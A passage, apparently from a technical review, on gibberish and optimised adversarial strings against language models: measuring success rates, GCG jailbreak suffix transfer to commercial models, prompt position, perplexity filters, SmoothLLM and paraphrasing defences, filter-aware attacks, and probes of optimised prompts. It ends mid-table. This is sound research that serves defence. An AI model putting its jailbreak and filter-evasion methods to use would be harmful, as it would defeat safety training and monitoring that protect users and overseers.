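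He and colleagues may have come across a bias of this kind. After they trained Qwen2.5-3B with their defence, random strings still flipped 38% of the film reviews, while GCG flipped only 26%. They suspect that the random strings exploited this model's tendency to turn negative reviews into positive ones. If so, the strings would have been far less successful at turning positive reviews into negative ones, and separate rates for each direction would have shown the difference.

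Howe and colleagues account for the base rate in another way, by excluding items the model already failed before the attack. In the classification tasks, they count only texts the model had classified correctly, and in a separate test with harmful requests, they count only requests it had refused. This avoids attributing the model's existing mistakes to the string. But resampling variation can still affect the results, because a model that refused a request once may comply the next time without an added string.

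### Success and the search budget

Because success depends on how many strings are tried, the most informative result is a curve of the success rate at each number of tries. If a random string had the same chance p of working on every item, the success rate after N independent tries would be 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Real items differ in p, which changes the shape of the curve. Suppose p is 1% for half of the items and one in 100,000 for the other half. Random drawing then succeeds on 32% of all items after 100 tries, 50% after 1,000 and 55% after 10,000. Extrapolating from a single budget can therefore be badly wrong, since the 32% figure would imply 98% after 1,000 tries if all items were alike.

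Howe and colleagues fitted a simple curve to their results. With ρ for the success rate and κ for the computing spent on the attack,

log₁₀( ρ / (1 − ρ) ) = a log₁₀ κ + b

While the success rate ρ is small, it grows roughly in proportion to κ raised to the power a, where κ measures the attacker's computing. Doubling the success rate takes four times the computing if a is 0.5 and twice the computing if a is 1. The slope a can be used to compare two attacks or two models without relying on an arbitrary stopping point. Howe and colleagues warn that a straight line can be a misleading fit for some of their models, so the slope shouldn't replace the measured points.

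A fair comparison plots results for random and optimised strings against the same measure of compute. Counting strings leaves out the compute used for gradients, and counting rounds favours GCG because each round tests many strings. The total should also include abandoned searches, since one success after five failed searches is a weaker result than a success on the first search.

### The best of 200 useless strings

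Searching creates another problem, even when nobody uses gradients. Suppose somebody tests 200 strings, none of which has any effect, on 100 questions. The model's true accuracy is 50%, and each answer is in effect a coin toss. The score for one string then has a standard deviation of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05

or five points. The highest of 200 such scores lies, on average, about 2.75 standard deviations above the mean, so the best string scores about

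50% + 2.75 × 5% ≈ 64%

A single useless string, with an expected score of 50%, has about a one in 300 chance of scoring 64% or more on 100 questions, so that score would pass an ordinary significance test. But if an experimenter tests 200 useless strings, at least one reaches 64% about half the time. The best string's expected score on 100 new questions is 50% again.

Luck can raise the best score more when more of the answers vary by chance. If the model always gets 40 of the questions right and 40 wrong and guesses on only the remaining 20, the standard deviation falls to 2.2 points and the best of 200 useless strings scores about 56%. Repeated runs without a string show how many answers vary.

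Testing a string on held-out questions, which play no part in choosing it, removes the advantage it gets from selection. Lu and colleagues' best-of-160 separators passed this test on classification tasks. Any string presented as the winner of a search should pass the same test, even if the search was just someone typing random text into a chat window until the model did something odd.

*FlipJev* (2026) is carefully designed, although its suffixes consist of ordinary words. The attack tries to flip a model's decisions about texts such as emails. When it finds a new best suffix, it queries the model three more times and accepts the suffix only if the answer flips at least twice. A useless suffix that flips an answer by chance in 10% of runs would pass this check only about 3% of the time.

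*FlipJev* also searches for a single suffix that works across a whole dataset. It uses 10 inputs for the search and tests the suffix on others, 30 for most datasets. Success rates range from 3% to 67% across 12 datasets. Testing on separate inputs removes the selection bias, but with 30 inputs, a rate near 50% still has a margin of error of about 18 points.

### Average-case and worst-case robustness

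Average-case robustness is the model's expected accuracy when someone adds a random string. Worst-case robustness is its accuracy when an attacker can choose the most harmful permitted string for each question. If one string in a million makes the model answer each question wrongly, its average-case accuracy is at least 99.9999%, but its worst-case accuracy is zero. The average case matters to a user who accidentally pastes garbage into a prompt, while the worst case matters to someone defending a spam filter.

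Good average-case results don't imply good worst-case results. In tests by He and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B had been trained with R2D2, a defence that uses texts GCG has attacked. The best of 500 random strings, which is already a harsher test than an average one, flipped the model's classification of only 8% of the film reviews, but GCG still flipped 58%. Howe and colleagues trained Pythia models on random strings and then attacked them with GCG. For small models, the training reduced the attack's success rate from over 95% to below 75%, and larger models benefited less.

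Accuracy with the worst string can't, by definition, be higher than average accuracy if both are measured on the same questions and the same set of permitted strings. But nobody can test every string, so experimenters use the strongest search they have and call the result the worst case. If the search misses harmful strings, the model looks safer than it is. On He and colleagues' defended Qwen model, random strings did more damage than ten rounds of GCG, so GCG can't have found the worst case.

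The guarantee also fails when the two tests use different strings or measure success differently. A model that withstands every attack on its refusals may still do arithmetic badly when noise surrounds the question. Resistance to ten-token suffixes doesn't guarantee accuracy with 500-token ones. So measured worst-case and average-case results can't replace each other.

### Does robustness follow performance?

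*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, by Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), argues that models become robust on a task once they are good at it. They tested nine open-weight models on six datasets, from film reviews to graduate-level science, with 100 questions from each. Every question appeared in 24 versions, which combined two wordings, two numbers of worked examples, two temperatures and three noise conditions. In one noise condition, random strings of 70 characters surrounded the prompt. In another, a different character such as a tab replaced the spaces.

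Their main measure counts a question as robust only if the model gives the same answer in all 24 versions. By this measure, performance explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness across models and datasets. On film reviews, where every model scored between 95% and 97%, robustness ranged from 81% to 94%.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compare these figures with a random baseline of a different kind from the ones above. It involves no random strings. It is the probability that a model with accuracy p would be right in all 24 versions if each answer were an independent draw:

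p²⁴

This is 48% when p is 97%, but only 0.5% when p is 80%. On film reviews the baseline was between 33% and 54%, so the models were much more consistent than independent draws would be.

That standard is easy to meet because some questions are harder than others. A model that always gets the same 97% of questions right and always gives the same wrong answers to the rest is perfectly consistent. Running one unchanged prompt 24 times at the same temperature would be a more demanding comparison, because it would show how much inconsistency comes from resampling alone. The 24 versions include no such repeats.

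Part of the link between performance and robustness is also arithmetic. If a model is right 99% of the time in each version, it must be right in all 24 versions on at least 76% of the questions. But performance doesn't explain every difference in robustness. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, OpenAI's open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b performed within a point of each other, but their robustness was 78% and 56%, respectively.

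The paper also cites ToRR in support. ToRR is an earlier benchmark of questions about tables, and it calls a model robust if its score on a question varies little between versions of that question. On FinQA, a set of financial questions, Llama 3.1 8B had the highest robustness in ToRR, at 0.63, but also the lowest accuracy, at 4%. Its scores were consistent mostly because it kept answering wrongly, so any measure of consistency needs to be reported with accuracy.

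The choice of noise had little effect on average accuracy, explaining at most 0.5% of the variation in right and wrong answers in an analysis of variance. For MMLU, a broad knowledge test, the published sums of squares imply that average scores under each noise condition were typically within about two points of the overall mean. This agrees with the small losses Romanou and colleagues measured when they padded prompts for strong models.

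Ashury-Tahan et al. exclude strong adversarial attacks from their claim, and results from He et al. support that caution. The classifiers in He et al. also scored at least 97% on film reviews before the attack, yet trying up to 500 random strings flipped the classification of 73% to 98% of the reviews, depending on the model. Although the two experiments used different models and setups, they suggest that a model that performs well on a task can be robust on average but very fragile in the worst case.

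### When a model marks the answers

Howe and colleagues chose classification tasks partly because a program can check a label exactly. A program can also check whether a reply matches a target sentence. It is harder to decide whether a free-form reply complies with a request, so researchers usually use another language model as the judge. Howe and colleagues used GPT-4o for their test with harmful requests, and Ciosek and colleagues used HarmBench's judge and a compressed version of Llama 3 70B.

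Suppose the judge misses a share m of the real successes and wrongly accepts a share f of the failures. If the true success rate is s, the observed rate is

s(1 − m) + (1 − s)f

With m at 10% and f at 5%, a string that never works appears to work 5% of the time, and one that works half the time appears to work 47.5% of the time, so the judge's errors shrink a true difference of 50 points to 42.5. Such errors could account for random suffixes' success rates of 1% to 8% in Ciosek and colleagues' experiment, but not for GCG's 49% or 60% on Qwen2.5, unless the judge's error rates were very different for replies to random suffixes and replies to GCG suffixes.

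Ciosek and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals by resampling the requests while keeping the judge's verdicts fixed. The intervals therefore account for chance in which requests were tested, but not for errors by the judge. On Qwen3-4B, they observed no successes and the interval had zero width, but the true success rate could still be above zero.

The calculation assumes that the judge makes the same errors in every condition, but gibberish can break that assumption. The string may affect the verdict of a judge that sees it, and a judge may label a garbled reply as compliance because the reply contains no refusal. Showing the judge only the original request and the reply removes the first problem. For the second, people should check a sample of verdicts from each condition without knowing which condition each reply came from.

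When a judge picks the best reply from a long search, as in Rando and Vaiter's experiment, a different judge or a person should score the final string on new questions.

### A protocol for testing a claim

The following steps apply to a published attack as well as to a string that somebody found by accident.

1. State the claim before the test. For steering, write down the target and the rule for success. For interference, list the tasks.
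2. Run the clean prompts at least twice, with the same model version, system prompt and temperature as in the later runs. Record the accuracy, the distribution of answers and the share on which the runs disagree.
3. Test at least 20 random strings of the same length in the same position. Report their average shift, their spread and how often they hit the target.
4. If the string came from a search, give random drawing the same budget and plot success against cost for both. State how many strings and searches failed.
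5. Fix the winning string and test it on questions that played no part in the search. Use several hundred if the claimed effect is only a few points, and run each question more than once.
6. Repeat the search for a target drawn by lot, to see whether the output follows the choice of target.
7. Check the scoring by hand on a sample from every condition, and count replies in the wrong format separately from wrong answers.
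8. Compare the results with the three claims. If answers change more often than between clean runs but accuracy holds and no target gains, the string has caused unpredictable change. Lower accuracy on many tasks, with no control over the replies, is broadband interference. Targeted steering requires the chosen output to appear clearly more often on new questions than it does in clean runs and with random strings.

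## Whether optimised strings survive a change of model, position or filter

A string can pass every step of that protocol and still work on only one model, at one position in the prompt, with no filter in place. Someone who wants to use it on a commercial service needs it to keep working when all of these conditions change.

The word "universal" has caused confusion. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace and colleagues (2019) used it to mean that a string works across inputs, and treated transfer to other models as a separate property.

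### Transfer to commercial models in 2023

Zou and colleagues claimed both properties for their strings. They optimised one string on 25 requests and four open models, two versions each of Vicuna and Guanaco, which are both fine-tuned from LLaMA. They optimised two more on the Vicuna models alone and made a fourth by joining the first three. The table shows the percentage of 388 new harmful requests that each of five commercial models complied with.

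| Model | Request alone | Plain instruction to start by agreeing | String from four models | At least one of four strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8 | 5.7 | 47.4 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4 | 8.0 | 13.1 | 29.1 | 46.9 |
| Claude 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 37.6 | 47.9 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 36.1 | 66.0 |

The rise on GPT-3.5 from 1.8% to 47.4% is far too large to be chance, so strings do transfer between some models. On Claude 2, the same string worked on only seven of the 388 requests. The last column allows several attempts per request, so it overstates how often any one string works. An overview passage in the paper gives higher figures, 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, which don't match the detailed results.

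PaLM-2 also had more chances to fail than the other models, because Zou and colleagues sampled eight replies from it for each prompt and counted the attack as successful if any reply complied. If every request were equally easy, the 36.1% success rate would correspond to only about 5% per reply.

Small changes to a string, or to the set of models it was optimised on, had very different effects on different models. The better of the two strings optimised on Vicuna alone worked on 2.6% of requests to Claude 1, compared with 37.6% for the string optimised on both Vicuna and Guanaco. The Vicuna-only string did slightly better on GPT-4. Joining three strings raised the success rate on GPT-3.5 to 79.6% but lowered it on PaLM-2 to 14.4%, and GPT-4 often responded to the long string with a request for clarification.

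Zou and colleagues suggest that one reason the strings worked so well on GPT models is that Vicuna's training data included ChatGPT output. They also found that a longer search can harm transfer. When they optimised a string on four open models, its success on commercial models rose at first and then declined, although the loss on the open models did not go back up. The later rounds were apparently fitting the string to peculiarities of those four models.

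### Later tests on open models

*Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) tested transfer among 13 open models and found that strings found on one model often failed on others. A later version of the paper uses the more accurate phrase "not consistently transferable". This finding is compatible with the high rates on GPT-3.5, but it means that similar rates can't be assumed for an untested model.

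Meade and colleagues also found that models safety-trained on pairs of preferred and rejected responses were extremely hard to attack, even with strings optimised directly on them, while models trained only on example responses were much easier to attack. The difference can't be absolute, because Zou and colleagues found a string that worked on 84% of new requests to LLaMA-2-Chat, which was also trained on such pairs.

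A larger experiment helps explain why transfer is so uneven. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) ran GCG 100 times for each of 100 harmful requests on four open models, producing 10,000 strings per model. Some requests were vulnerable to many strings, and some strings worked on many requests. A string could fail on the request it was optimised for but work on others.

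Ball and colleagues tested whether strings carry over better between requests with similar meanings, using 990,000 combinations of string and new request for each language model. Similarity in meaning explained less than 5% of the variation in success. A statistical model that also allowed for differences among individual requests and among individual strings explained 61% to 79%.

Strings optimised on Llama 3.2 1B worked better on Qwen2.5-3B than strings optimised on Qwen did on Llama. Ball and colleagues describe Llama as the more strongly aligned model, and it was harder to attack even with strings optimised on it. This fits the idea that transfer depends heavily on how resistant the target is, although the comparison covers only one pair of models. Ball and colleagues also used their findings to make attacks more successful, so the transfer rates measured so far are not an upper limit.

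Melamed and colleagues' evil twins may transfer between models partly because they contain fragments such as "of stars", whose ordinary meaning any language model can use. But a string that overcomes a refusal has to counteract safety training, which differs between developers.

### Moving the string

Most GCG experiments put the string after the request. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) tested putting the same tokens before it. They used five open models with about seven billion parameters each and 100 harmful requests, with GPT-4 as the judge.

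The table covers strings optimised to come after the request. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of requests on which the string worked when placed after the request, and the second is the percentage on which it worked in at least one of the two positions, before or after.

| Optimised on | Tested on DeepSeek | Qwen2.5 | Mistral | Llama 2 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 11 / 12 | 0 / 0 | 33 / 39 | 0 / 0 | 25 / 61 |
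| Qwen2.5 | 19 / 27 | 45 / 46 | 34 / 43 | 0 / 0 | 15 / 52 |
| Mistral | 11 / 13 | 1 / 1 | 94 / 94 | 0 / 0 | 19 / 63 |
| Llama 2 | 20 / 25 | 4 / 5 | 44 / 59 | 40 / 41 | 24 / 73 |
| Vicuna | 10 / 12 | 1 / 1 | 34 / 44 | 0 / 0 | 91 / 97 |

In their original position, the strings worked on average 56% of the time on the model they were optimised on and 15% of the time on the others. Transfer depended more on the target model than on the source model. No string from another model worked on Llama 2, while strings from every source model sometimes worked on Mistral and Vicuna. On DeepSeek, strings from Qwen and Llama 2 worked more often than DeepSeek's own, so the searches on DeepSeek must have missed many strings that work.

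Eddoubi and colleagues conclude that testing only one position underestimates the risk, but they don't report how often the strings worked in the new position alone. The second number in each cell can't be lower than the first, because it counts a success on either of two attempts. Trying the string twice in the same position could also raise it, if the replies or the judge's verdicts varied. Gains of one or two points are therefore weak evidence that position matters.

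The missing success rate, for strings in the new position, must be at least the difference between the two numbers and at most the second number. For Mistral's own strings, it could be anything from 0% to 94%, so moving them may have destroyed their effect or not changed it at all. For strings from Llama 2 tested on Vicuna, it was at least 49%, about twice the 24% in the original position.

Strings optimised on the other four models to come before the request worked on Vicuna for 48% to 54% of requests when kept in that position. Such similar rates from four different models suggest that almost any odd text before a request might weaken Vicuna's refusals. Testing random strings in the same position would show whether the optimisation mattered, but the published tables include neither that test nor the success rate for requests with no added string.

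The better position for optimising a string depended on the model. On Qwen, searches succeeded 60% of the time when the string was placed before the request and 45% when it was placed after. On Mistral, the rates were 71% before and 94% after.

### How many of the tokens matter

Another test of a string's robustness is whether it still works with fewer tokens. *Mask-GCG* (Mu, Ying and colleagues, 2025) scaled each token's embedding by a weight between zero and one. It added a penalty on the total weight to the usual loss, so a token tended to keep a high weight only if it helped to produce the target. During the search, it removed tokens with low weights and put them back if the loss rose.

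Tests of the method used LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-2-13B and Vicuna-7B with 50 harmful requests. On average, it removed less than one token from 20-token strings (4.1%) and just over two from 30-token strings (7.5%). The largest reduction was from 30 tokens to 18.

The average success rate stayed at 77% for the 20-token strings and fell from 81% to 78% for the longer ones. Mu and colleagues found no significant loss, but with 50 requests they could easily have missed a modest one. On LLaMA-2-13B, for example, the rate for 20-token strings fell from 74% to 66%. They also counted any reply without a listed refusal phrase as a success, so nonsense could count.

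Mu and colleagues' method kept nearly every token, and their result shows this at least as clearly as it shows the redundancy they present it as evidence for. This agrees with Cherepanova and Zou's finding that most of their strings stopped working after losing a single token. But unlike Cherepanova and Zou, Mu and colleagues removed tokens while the search was still running, so the search could adjust the remaining ones. Their result therefore doesn't show that someone could delete the same tokens from a finished string without harm. It also doesn't show that every remaining token was essential, since a less cautious rule might have removed more.

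Removing tokens also made the strings slightly more probable. Their median perplexity under GPT-2, a small model from 2019, fell from 4,584 to 3,486. Both values are far above those of most ordinary prompts, so the strings are easy to detect.

### Perplexity filters

Before the main model answers a prompt, a perplexity filter measures how improbable the prompt is and flags it if the score is above a threshold. The filter tests whether a string can reach the model undetected, but doesn't change the string's effect on the model.

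Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used GCG to produce 1,407 attack prompts for 67 harmful requests. They excluded prompts where the search had left its starting row of exclamation marks in place. All the remaining prompts had a GPT-2 perplexity above 200, and nearly 90% of the attack prompts were above 1,000.

Some harmless prompts scored even higher than the attacks, in some cases ten times as high. They tended to be short phrases or to contain code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports, for example, that GPT-2 gives "This film is good" a perplexity of 137 and "This film is goodd" a perplexity of 1,045. A filter with a threshold of 1,000 would flag the second sentence because of one extra letter.

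To reduce such false alarms, Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier on both the perplexity and the length of a prompt. Length helps because a GCG prompt contains a whole request and a long string, while many of the harmless prompts with extreme perplexity were very short. The classifier caught 355 of the 359 GCG prompts in the test set (98.9%). It caught none of 23 prompts that people had written to get around safety training, because these read like ordinary text.

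Alon and Kamfonas don't state a false-alarm rate, but their other figures imply one. They report an F2 score, which weights missed attacks more heavily than false alarms:

F2 = 5 × caught / (5 × caught + 4 × missed + false alarms)

The filter scored 99.1% without the handwritten prompts and 94.2% with them. It caught 355 prompts in both cases, missing four in the first and 27 in the second. From these figures, we can work out that it raised exactly one false alarm on about 26,000 ordinary test prompts, which is an excellent result. However, about two thirds of the ordinary prompts in the study came from a single collection of instructions, and the filter may do worse on what people type into a chatbot.

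Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested two simpler perplexity filters on five open models. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any harmful request without an optimised string. One filter scored the whole prompt, and the other scored it in windows of ten tokens so that a long readable passage couldn't hide a short string. The whole-prompt filter caught at least 99% of GCG prompts on every model, and the windowed filter caught practically all of them.

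The filters also raised many false alarms. On a standard set of harmless instructions, the whole-prompt filter flagged 6.3% on average and the windowed filter 8.9%, with rates ranging from 2.5% to 16.2% depending on the model and the filter. If one prompt in 1,000 contained an attack string, a filter that caught every attack but had a 6.3% false-alarm rate would also flag about 63 harmless prompts for each attack, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct. Jain and colleagues consider it untenable to reject so many honest users, but suggest that a service could pass flagged prompts to other defences.

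The same detection can defeat a harmless use of optimised strings. Developers who want to prove that a competitor is running a copy of their model can send the suspected copy a fingerprint, which is a string to which only their model gives a particular reply. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) compares 128 GCG-based fingerprints with real chatbot queries and finds that perplexity separates them almost perfectly. Someone running a copy could therefore refuse to answer the fingerprints while still serving ordinary customers.

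A perplexity threshold chosen for one scoring model doesn't carry over to another. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that perplexities from different language models are not comparable, and proposes a common measure based on short sequences of tokens instead. It also describes low perplexity as a de facto requirement for attacks, because perplexity filters are now an established defence.

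### Changing the prompt before the model reads it

Optimised strings are fragile, so a service can also defend against them by slightly altering every prompt. SmoothLLM, which Robey, Wong and colleagues proposed in 2023, makes several copies of a prompt and randomly changes some characters in each. It runs the model on every copy, checks whether most of the replies comply or refuse, and returns one of the replies in that majority. Robey and colleagues reported that this cut the success rate of GCG strings to below 1% on several models.

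A rough calculation shows how voting helps. Suppose a string survives the changes in any one copy with probability q, independently of the others, and the service makes 11 copies. The attack wins the vote if the string survives in at least six:

P(attack wins) = Σ C(11, k) qᵏ (1 − q)^(11−k), for k from 6 to 11

If q, the chance that a string survives a change, is 30%, the attack wins the vote about 8% of the time. If q is 10%, it wins about 0.03% of the time. The 30% figure roughly matches Cherepanova and Zou's results for changing one token, and the 10% figure roughly matches their results for changing two or more, though their strings had to produce an exact sentence, which is harder than preventing a refusal. Some strings also survive more often than others. One that survives 70% of changes would win the vote about 92% of the time, so voting works badly against an attacker who finds such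 a string.

Voting over 11 copies takes 11 times as much computing as answering once. The changes can also make answers to harmless questions less accurate. In Romanou and colleagues' tests, typing errors lowered GPT-5's accuracy by more than nine points, although the errors affected about half of all words and a defence might need fewer.

Jain and colleagues tested two related defences that change the prompt without a vote. In the first, GPT-3.5 paraphrased the whole prompt, which usually removed the string. The second kept the text but split it into tokens differently by randomly skipping 40% of the tokenizer's merges. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests the models complied with.

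| Model | Request alone | With string | With string, paraphrased | With string, split differently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 5 | 79 | 5 | 52 |
| Guanaco-7B | 31 | 96 | 33 | 52 |
| Alpaca-7B | 95 | 96 | 88 | not reported |
| Falcon-7B | 78 | 70 | not reported | 78 |

On Vicuna and Guanaco, paraphrasing removed almost all of the string's effect. Splitting the same text into different tokens removed part of it, so these strings depend on their exact tokens as well as their letters. Alpaca and Falcon complied with most requests even without the string, so their high success rates with it don't show whether it transferred.

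Both defences had side effects. Paraphrasing lowered the quality of replies to harmless instructions by about 10% to 15%, partly because GPT-3.5 sometimes answered an instruction instead of rewording it. Splitting the text differently lowered Vicuna's score on the same quality test from 54.4% to 47.6%. Vicuna also complied with 11% of harmful requests that had no optimised string attached, up from 6% with normal splitting in that experiment, perhaps because its safety training had covered only text split in the normal way.

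### Attackers who know about the filter

These detection rates apply to strings that nobody designed to escape detection. An attacker who knows about a filter can include it in the search. Jain and colleagues did this by adding a penalty for high perplexity to the GCG loss:

loss = (1 − α) × target loss + α × perplexity loss

Raising α makes the string more probable but gives the search less freedom to find one that produces the target. With α at 0.1, the strings almost always passed the whole-prompt filter but passed the windowed filter only about 20% of the time. The most successful of three string lengths worked on 52% of requests and passed the windowed filter 32% of the time, so at most 32% of those attacks did both. As α increased further, the strings soon did worse than no string.

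Paraphrasing was easier to defeat, at least for an attacker with full access to the paraphrasing model. Using LLaMA-2-7B as the paraphraser, Jain and colleagues found an input that made it reproduce a ten-token attack string exactly. They consider this much harder when the attacker can't see the paraphrasing model. They also tried to beat the altered splitting with strings of single characters separated by spaces. Against that defence, the new strings worked on 11% of requests on Vicuna, compared with 52% for the original strings. The two kinds did about equally well on Guanaco (50% for the new strings and 52% for the originals) and Falcon (81% and 78%).

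Jain and colleagues concluded in 2023 that filters might be more effective for text than they had been for images, but warned that better search methods could change this. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of those defences had attack success rates close to zero in their original evaluations.

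That result covers defences against attacks in general, so it doesn't mean that gibberish gets through 90% of the time. Nasr and colleagues used human testers and reinforcement learning as well as gradients and random search, and an attacker who can choose any method has little reason to use a meaningless string. The 23 handwritten prompts that Alon and Kamfonas's classifier missed had already shown that ordinary language gets past a perplexity filter.

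### Models of 2026

The transfer results for commercial services come from 2023 models, and the newest models in the later experiments described here date from 2024. Developers publish safety results for new models in system cards, but no card for a 2026 model appears to give a separate success rate for gibberish strings. An overall success rate for attacks on safety training is not a substitute, because it combines gibberish strings with readable prompts. If the rate covers a whole service, it also doesn't distinguish strings that the model ignored from strings that a filter blocked first.

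## What meaningless strings do inside the model

To study how a string works, and not only how often it succeeds, researchers can record what an open-weight model computes and compare ordinary prompts with random and optimised strings. A hidden state is the list of numbers that a layer computes for one token and passes to the next layer. A probe is a simple classifier trained on hidden states to test whether they contain a given piece of information, such as whether a prompt is natural or optimised. Ablation means switching off part of the network, or removing part of the prompt, to see whether the output depends on it.

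### An early case for a separate pathway

In *Unnatural language processing*, Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023) tested how well two OPT models, with 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters, completed facts such as which continent a place belongs to. Some prompts were written by people, and others were five-token strings found with AutoPrompt, such as "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough", which followed the name of the place. On the larger model, the AutoPrompt strings produced the right answer 46.1% of the time, compared with 28.8% for the human prompts.

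For each pair of prompts, Kervadec and colleagues counted the internal units active for both and divided by the number active for at least one. This overlap was 33% to 66% for two prompts of the same kind, but only 13% to 26% for prompts of different kinds. A simple classifier could also distinguish the kinds of prompt at every layer, even on tasks it hadn't seen in training. The researchers concluded that the models had accidentally developed a distinct pathway for unnatural language.

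They also looked at which words most strongly activated the units typical of each kind of prompt. Units typical of human prompts responded mostly to well-formed words, while those typical of AutoPrompt strings responded more to code and symbols. But only four units per model qualified as typical of AutoPrompt strings, and in the larger model these also responded to many ordinary words. The comparison also included no random strings, so any odd text may produce the same low overlap.

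### Which tokens carry the effect

In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) examined 17 open models with up to three billion parameters. They also trained a small model on children's stories, with whole words as tokens, so that its optimised prompts would consist of readable words. They found the prompts with the method Melamed and colleagues had introduced for evil twins, which searches for a string that produces the same replies as a readable prompt.

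Researchers removed each token in turn and used KL divergence to measure how much the distribution of replies changed. For "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass.", the search found a string that began "Bee Squeak Dickie paw" and ended "glanced dancers." Removing its full stop changed the replies by 16.2, removing "Bee" by 2.8 and removing "dancers" by 0.7. The full stop also mattered most in the original sentence, at 14.8, followed by "Tom" at 7.7.

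In optimised prompts, one token usually had much more influence than the rest. In the base models, which have had no chat training, that token was most often a punctuation mark. Otherwise, nouns were the most common kind of token at every level of influence. Natural prompts depended on punctuation and nouns in a similar way, so this pattern doesn't distinguish the two kinds of prompt.

Melamed and colleagues could examine the training text of two models, and for both, optimised prompts contained rarer tokens than natural ones. They suggest that rare tokens may be under-trained and therefore give the search a stronger signal. However, most tokens in a vocabulary are rare, so a search that draws from all of it would pick many rare tokens even if rarity had no benefit. Comparing the optimised prompts with random strings would show whether the search picks rare tokens more often than chance.

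Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, examined what individual tokens do. Their main experiment used 208 ten-token strings, each of which made the model Pythia-6.9B produce a chosen continuation exactly. On average, they could delete about two tokens from a string without changing the output. For the chat version of OLMo-7B, the average was only 0.4 tokens.

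The last token in each string was the hardest to remove or replace, and it usually led naturally into the output. The pair it formed with the output's first token was about as common in the model's training text as pairs in ordinary writing, whereas most neighbouring pairs inside the strings never occurred in that text.

Rakotonirina and colleagues then replaced each remaining token with each of the 10,000 most common tokens. Some tokens were fillers that could be swapped for hundreds of unrelated tokens without changing the output. Others had only a few such substitutes, often with related meanings, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". In one string, replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" changed the output from the largest city in Arizona to the largest city in Canada, so the model was evidently using the ordinary meaning of at least that token.

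This tendency was modest overall. When a replacement changed exactly one word of the output, the new token was closer in meaning to the new word than to the old one in 59% of cases, compared with about 50% by chance. Shuffling the tokens destroyed the output even when the last token stayed in place, so their order also mattered.

Natural prompts behaved much the same way in these tests. Rakotonirina and colleagues could delete an average of 61% of a natural prompt's tokens without changing the continuation. The last token again mattered most, and shuffling the tokens was just as disruptive. The researchers take this as evidence that optimised strings work through the model's general way of processing language, which relies less on grammar than its fluent output suggests.

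### Detectable, but not necessarily separate

Melamed and colleagues trained probes at every layer to test whether optimised prompts have distinctive hidden states. Each probe received only the few values in the last token's hidden state that differed most, on average, between natural and optimised prompts. Even with very few values, the probes distinguished the two kinds of prompt with high accuracy.

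As baselines, Melamed and colleagues trained probes to separate natural prompts from other natural prompts and from random ones. Accuracy was close to chance in both cases. The result for random prompts is surprising, because they should be at least as unusual as optimised ones. If it holds up, the probes trained on optimised prompts must have detected something more specific than unusual text, but the experiment needs repeating with several kinds of random string.

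A probe's success doesn't show that the model uses a separate mechanism. A probe could also distinguish uppercase prompts from lowercase ones, even if the model used the same mechanism to answer both. Hidden states contain a lot of information that has little or no effect on the output. An experimenter has to change the distinctive values to find out whether they affect the output.

Melamed and colleagues tested whether optimised prompts depend on a dedicated subspace, meaning a set of internal directions that natural prompts don't need. They set the most distinctive values in a layer to zero and checked how much the ten most likely next tokens changed. If optimised prompts depended on such a subspace, the change should have been much larger for them than for natural prompts. In most layers of each model, it was about the same for both. Zeroing the distinctive values also had more effect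 than zeroing randomly chosen ones, so the distinctive values do matter, but natural prompts depend on them too.

The result is evidence against a simple dedicated subspace, but the ablation could miss a mechanism spread over many layers, or over combinations of values that look unremarkable individually. In some models, the ablation also had a stronger effect in the first and last layers.

Melamed and colleagues also compared the predictions for a natural prompt and its optimised counterpart at each layer. They converted the last token's hidden state into a provisional prediction, using the step that normally follows the final layer, and measured the KL divergence between the two prompts' predictions. In the chat models, the predictions were similar in the early layers, diverged in the middle layers and converged sharply in the last few. In the base models, they tended to differ more from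 the start, but also converged late.

The predictions converge in the late layers partly because Melamed and colleagues kept only twins whose replies were close to those of the originals. The divergence in the middle layers is more informative because the search didn't require it. It suggests that the network can reach similar predictions through partly different computations. But middle layers aren't trained to produce predictions directly, so the provisional predictions read from them are only a rough guide to what the network is computing.

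Melamed and colleagues suggest that a service could run a simple probe at a middle layer and flag suspicious prompts before the model has finished processing them. The filter would only need the activations at that layer to correlate reliably with such prompts, whatever the cause.

### Optimised and random changes compared

In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared optimised and random tokens. They replaced tokens in 300 Wikipedia passages instead of adding a string. For the optimised tokens, they used HotFlip to choose replacements that raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the text. For the baseline, they put random tokens in exactly the positions that HotFlip had changed.

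The table gives results for three of the six models, with replacements in up to 30% of positions. The last two columns show how much of the generated text changed, measured by the number of edits needed to turn one output into the other.

| Model | Loss, random tokens | Loss, HotFlip | Output changed, random tokens | Output changed, HotFlip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 8.52 | 11.03 | 57% | 64% |
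| GPT-2 XL | 8.29 | 10.34 | 58% | 62% |
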